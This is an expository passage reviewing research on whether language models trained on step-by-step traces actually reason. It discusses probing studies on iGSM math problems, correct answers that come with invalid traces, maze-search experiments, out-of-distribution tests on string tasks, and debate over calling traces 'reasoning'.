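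Before the model wrote any of its solution, the probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on those with 23. Other probes could identify which quantities the model had already computed, their values, and which quantities depended on which others. The dependency probe worked even for quantities the question did not need.

A probe can find information that a model never uses. The best evidence that these models do use it comes from their mistakes. When Ye and colleagues asked new questions about existing problems, the models sometimes computed unnecessary quantities. The probes wrongly classed between 51% and 83% of these as necessary, although their accuracy across all the quantities in these problems was about 90% or higher. Errors in the internal state therefore tended to accompany errors in the written steps. This is only a correlation, and a stronger test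 would change the internal state and see whether the written steps changed too.

The planning seems to be spread across the model's layers. Lower layers identified needed quantities close to the one in the question, and higher layers identified more distant ones. Depth also mattered for accuracy. A 20-layer model solved 87% of problems with 32 operations, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 27%.

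General language models may plan much less. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) probed such models on a range of tasks and found that they had a "myopic horizon". An iGSM model is trained on only one kind of problem, with solutions that never include an unneeded step, which gives it an unusually strong incentive to plan.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with models trained only on valid, minimal traces of up to 15 operations. They scored the answer and the trace separately.

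| Operations | Correct answer (% of problems) | Correct answer and valid trace (% of problems) | Invalid traces among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 31.6 |

In the manatee problem, a model can reach the right answer through an invalid step. The number of organs in a manatee is its 18 ilea plus its 21 salivary glands. A model that instead adds the 18 ilea to the number of manatees in a salt marsh has used the wrong quantity, but it gets the same answer because there are also 21 manatees.

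On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 352 cases the checking program could not parse the trace, for example because it used a symbol it had never defined. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantities. In 234 of these the step still gave the right value, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Most of these traces look like real derivations with an error that didn't affect the answer, so they are weak evidence that the model got its answer independently of the trace.

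The checker also rejects some steps that are mathematically sound. The manatee problem says that each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a salt marsh, so swapping one number for the other is valid, but the checker marks it as an error. Even if all 234 cases of this general kind were sound, 21.7% of the correct answers would still have invalid traces.

The checker also misses some errors, because it checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. One "valid" trace multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile, which gave the wrong total. At 23 operations, 109 traces passed the check but ended in a wrong answer.

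The figure of 31.6% can't apply to the original models. Ye and colleagues reported correct answers with valid traces on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, so at most 23.2% could have had a correct answer with an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe, but their newer models reached only 39.7% on the same measure, and training for twice as long barely helped. Across their three runs, the share of correct answers that had valid traces was fairly stable, at 68% to 71%.

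### Do short solutions show planning?

Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether minimal traces are a sign of planning. They trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model. When a tenth of the training traces were minimal, the share rose to 74%. Minimality therefore depends heavily on the training data. This doesn't rule out planning, because a model trained to write out everything will do so even if it can tell which steps matter.

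Their second test, re-asking, keeps the problem the same but changes the question. This test is more revealing. In training, the question always asks for the final quantity, the one that nothing else depends on, so a model could write minimal traces by always working towards that quantity, whatever the question.

The original manatee question, about the organs in a salt marsh, needs all five steps. If the question instead asks how many salivary glands a manatee has, the first three steps are enough, and the two that add up organs are unnecessary. The number of walruses in the estuary is irrelevant to both questions.

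Re-asking raised the share of correct answers that included unneeded steps from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with many more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities the model computed led to the original answer, although such quantities made up only 18% to 28% of the unneeded ones available. In the manatee problem, the model tends to add up the organs anyway but almost never computes the walruses.

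The models clearly tend to work towards the original answer. But when the question changed, more than 90% of the correct answers still had no unneeded steps, so Puduppully and colleagues go too far in concluding that minimality fails. A model that did not use the question would have written unneeded steps far more often. Even working towards the original answer takes some planning, because a model has to identify which quantities lead to the final one. With the original questions, the models almost always left out the irrelevant quantities, even in the version with many more of them.

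Ye and colleagues had already seen the same unneeded steps in 2024, with an average of fewer than one unneeded quantity for every two solutions, and attributed them to errors in the model's planning. Both groups' results suggest that these models plan, but less flexibly than their performance on the standard questions implies.

### Mazes with correct training traces

The maze models also wrote more invalid traces as problems got harder. Stechly and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes with correct A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes that need shorter or longer searches. A trace is invalid if, for example, it explores a wall or a cell that is not on the open list.

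| Length of the correct A* trace (tokens) | Correct plans (%) | Valid traces among correct plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500, as in training | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

Some decline is inevitable because one mistake makes a whole trace invalid, and a longer trace has more room for mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that length explains less than half of it. The training-range mazes average about 2,250 tokens and the hardest about 4,250. If the model were equally reliable over every stretch of a trace, the share of valid traces in the hardest group would be

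$$0.879^{\,4250/2250} \approx 0.78$$

The actual share was 0.52, so the model also made more mistakes per token. A student that had fully learned A* would not become less reliable just because the search was longer.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's correct answers less likely to come with valid traces, since it usually rewards only the answer. Stechly and colleagues applied it to a model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls. On new mazes of this kind, the model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But the model trained on Wilson mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on new Wilson mazes, and about 98% of its correct plans still had valid traces.

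### Does the skill transfer?

We might expect learning to reason to help a student with other subjects, but a decline in those subjects doesn't show that it has failed to learn to reason, because fine-tuning can overwrite old abilities while it adds new ones. In 2023, Fu and colleagues reported that their students had become better at multi-step mathematics but lost some of their general abilities. Luo and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a student trained on R1 traces.

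*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer with simple tasks. The researchers trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace gives the string after the first operation.

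| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct trace (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except position twice | Position twice | 100 | 0.01 |
| All except alphabet twice | Alphabet twice | 100 | 0.01 |
| Alphabet, then position | Position, then alphabet | 0 | 100 |
| Position, then alphabet | Alphabet, then position | 0 | 100 |

In the first two rows, the models did the first operation correctly and then failed, although they had practised both operations. They probably continued with the combination they knew. In the last two rows, they got the right answer from the wrong intermediate step. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model that always uses the familiar order still gets the right answer.

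Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But their models could fit the training data without learning each operation separately, because two operations make only four combinations and a model can learn each combination as its own task. It could not do that with the billions of templates in iGSM. Fine-tuning on data that included about 0.015% of the missing combination quickly fixed the models' failure on it. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on patterns in their training data, but it could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

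Their theory doesn't imply that failure is inevitable. It limits the expected loss on test problems, $R_{\text{test}}$:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the actual test loss can be lower. If no test problem could have appeared in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is above $B$, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible test losses. This is true of the longer iGSM problems, yet the models solved most of them.

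*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) offers a theory that fits both results better. It treats a solution as repeated use of one predictor that produces the next step from the current state. A long problem may be unlike anything in training even though each of its steps is familiar. The gap between training and test performance then includes a term that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. An iGSM problem with 23 operations mostly repeats familiar kinds of step. In the letter tasks, however, the models had never seen the second operation follow the first.

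In a blog post, Goedecke objects that such a small example can't support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, but they used the same artificial tasks, which they acknowledge may not capture the richness of natural language.

### Should traces be called reasoning?

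Kambhampati and colleagues think that researchers should stop calling the tokens a model produces before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They object to the assumption that a person can read these tokens as an account of how the model reached its answer. When a passage makes sense to a reader, they say, this could be accidental. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model.

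Much of their evidence comes from their own group's work, including the maze and question-answering experiments with irrelevant or incorrect traces. They also cite a study in which seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made people more likely to accept wrong answers that they could not check themselves. In another of their studies, students distilled from R1's traces were more accurate than students distilled from easier-to-follow traces, but people rated R1's traces the least interpretable.

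Stechly and colleagues extend the argument to trace length, which some researchers treat as a measure of effort. When they tested their maze model on the kind of maze it had trained on, it wrote longer traces for mazes that needed longer searches, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02.

As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task $T$, a useful addition $A$ is any text for which

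$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

This definition doesn't require $A$ to make sense to a person. A valid derivation meets it, and so does a swapped trace that happens to help, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular student reasons.

An invalid trace doesn't show whether a student has learned to reason either, because, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge, a model can do useful computation in its layers without writing it down. Their model trained without traces must have done this on the shorter problems. A valid trace isn't enough evidence either, since a model could write correct steps but get its answer some other way. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell similarly says in Quanta Magazine that reasoning text improves results but "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model.

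The case against treating traces as reliable explanations is therefore stronger than the case that models don't reason. On iGSM problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace, and the probes detected matching information inside similar models. These models sometimes made mistakes on longer problems, but people do too, so the mistakes are weak evidence that the models hadn't learned a procedure.
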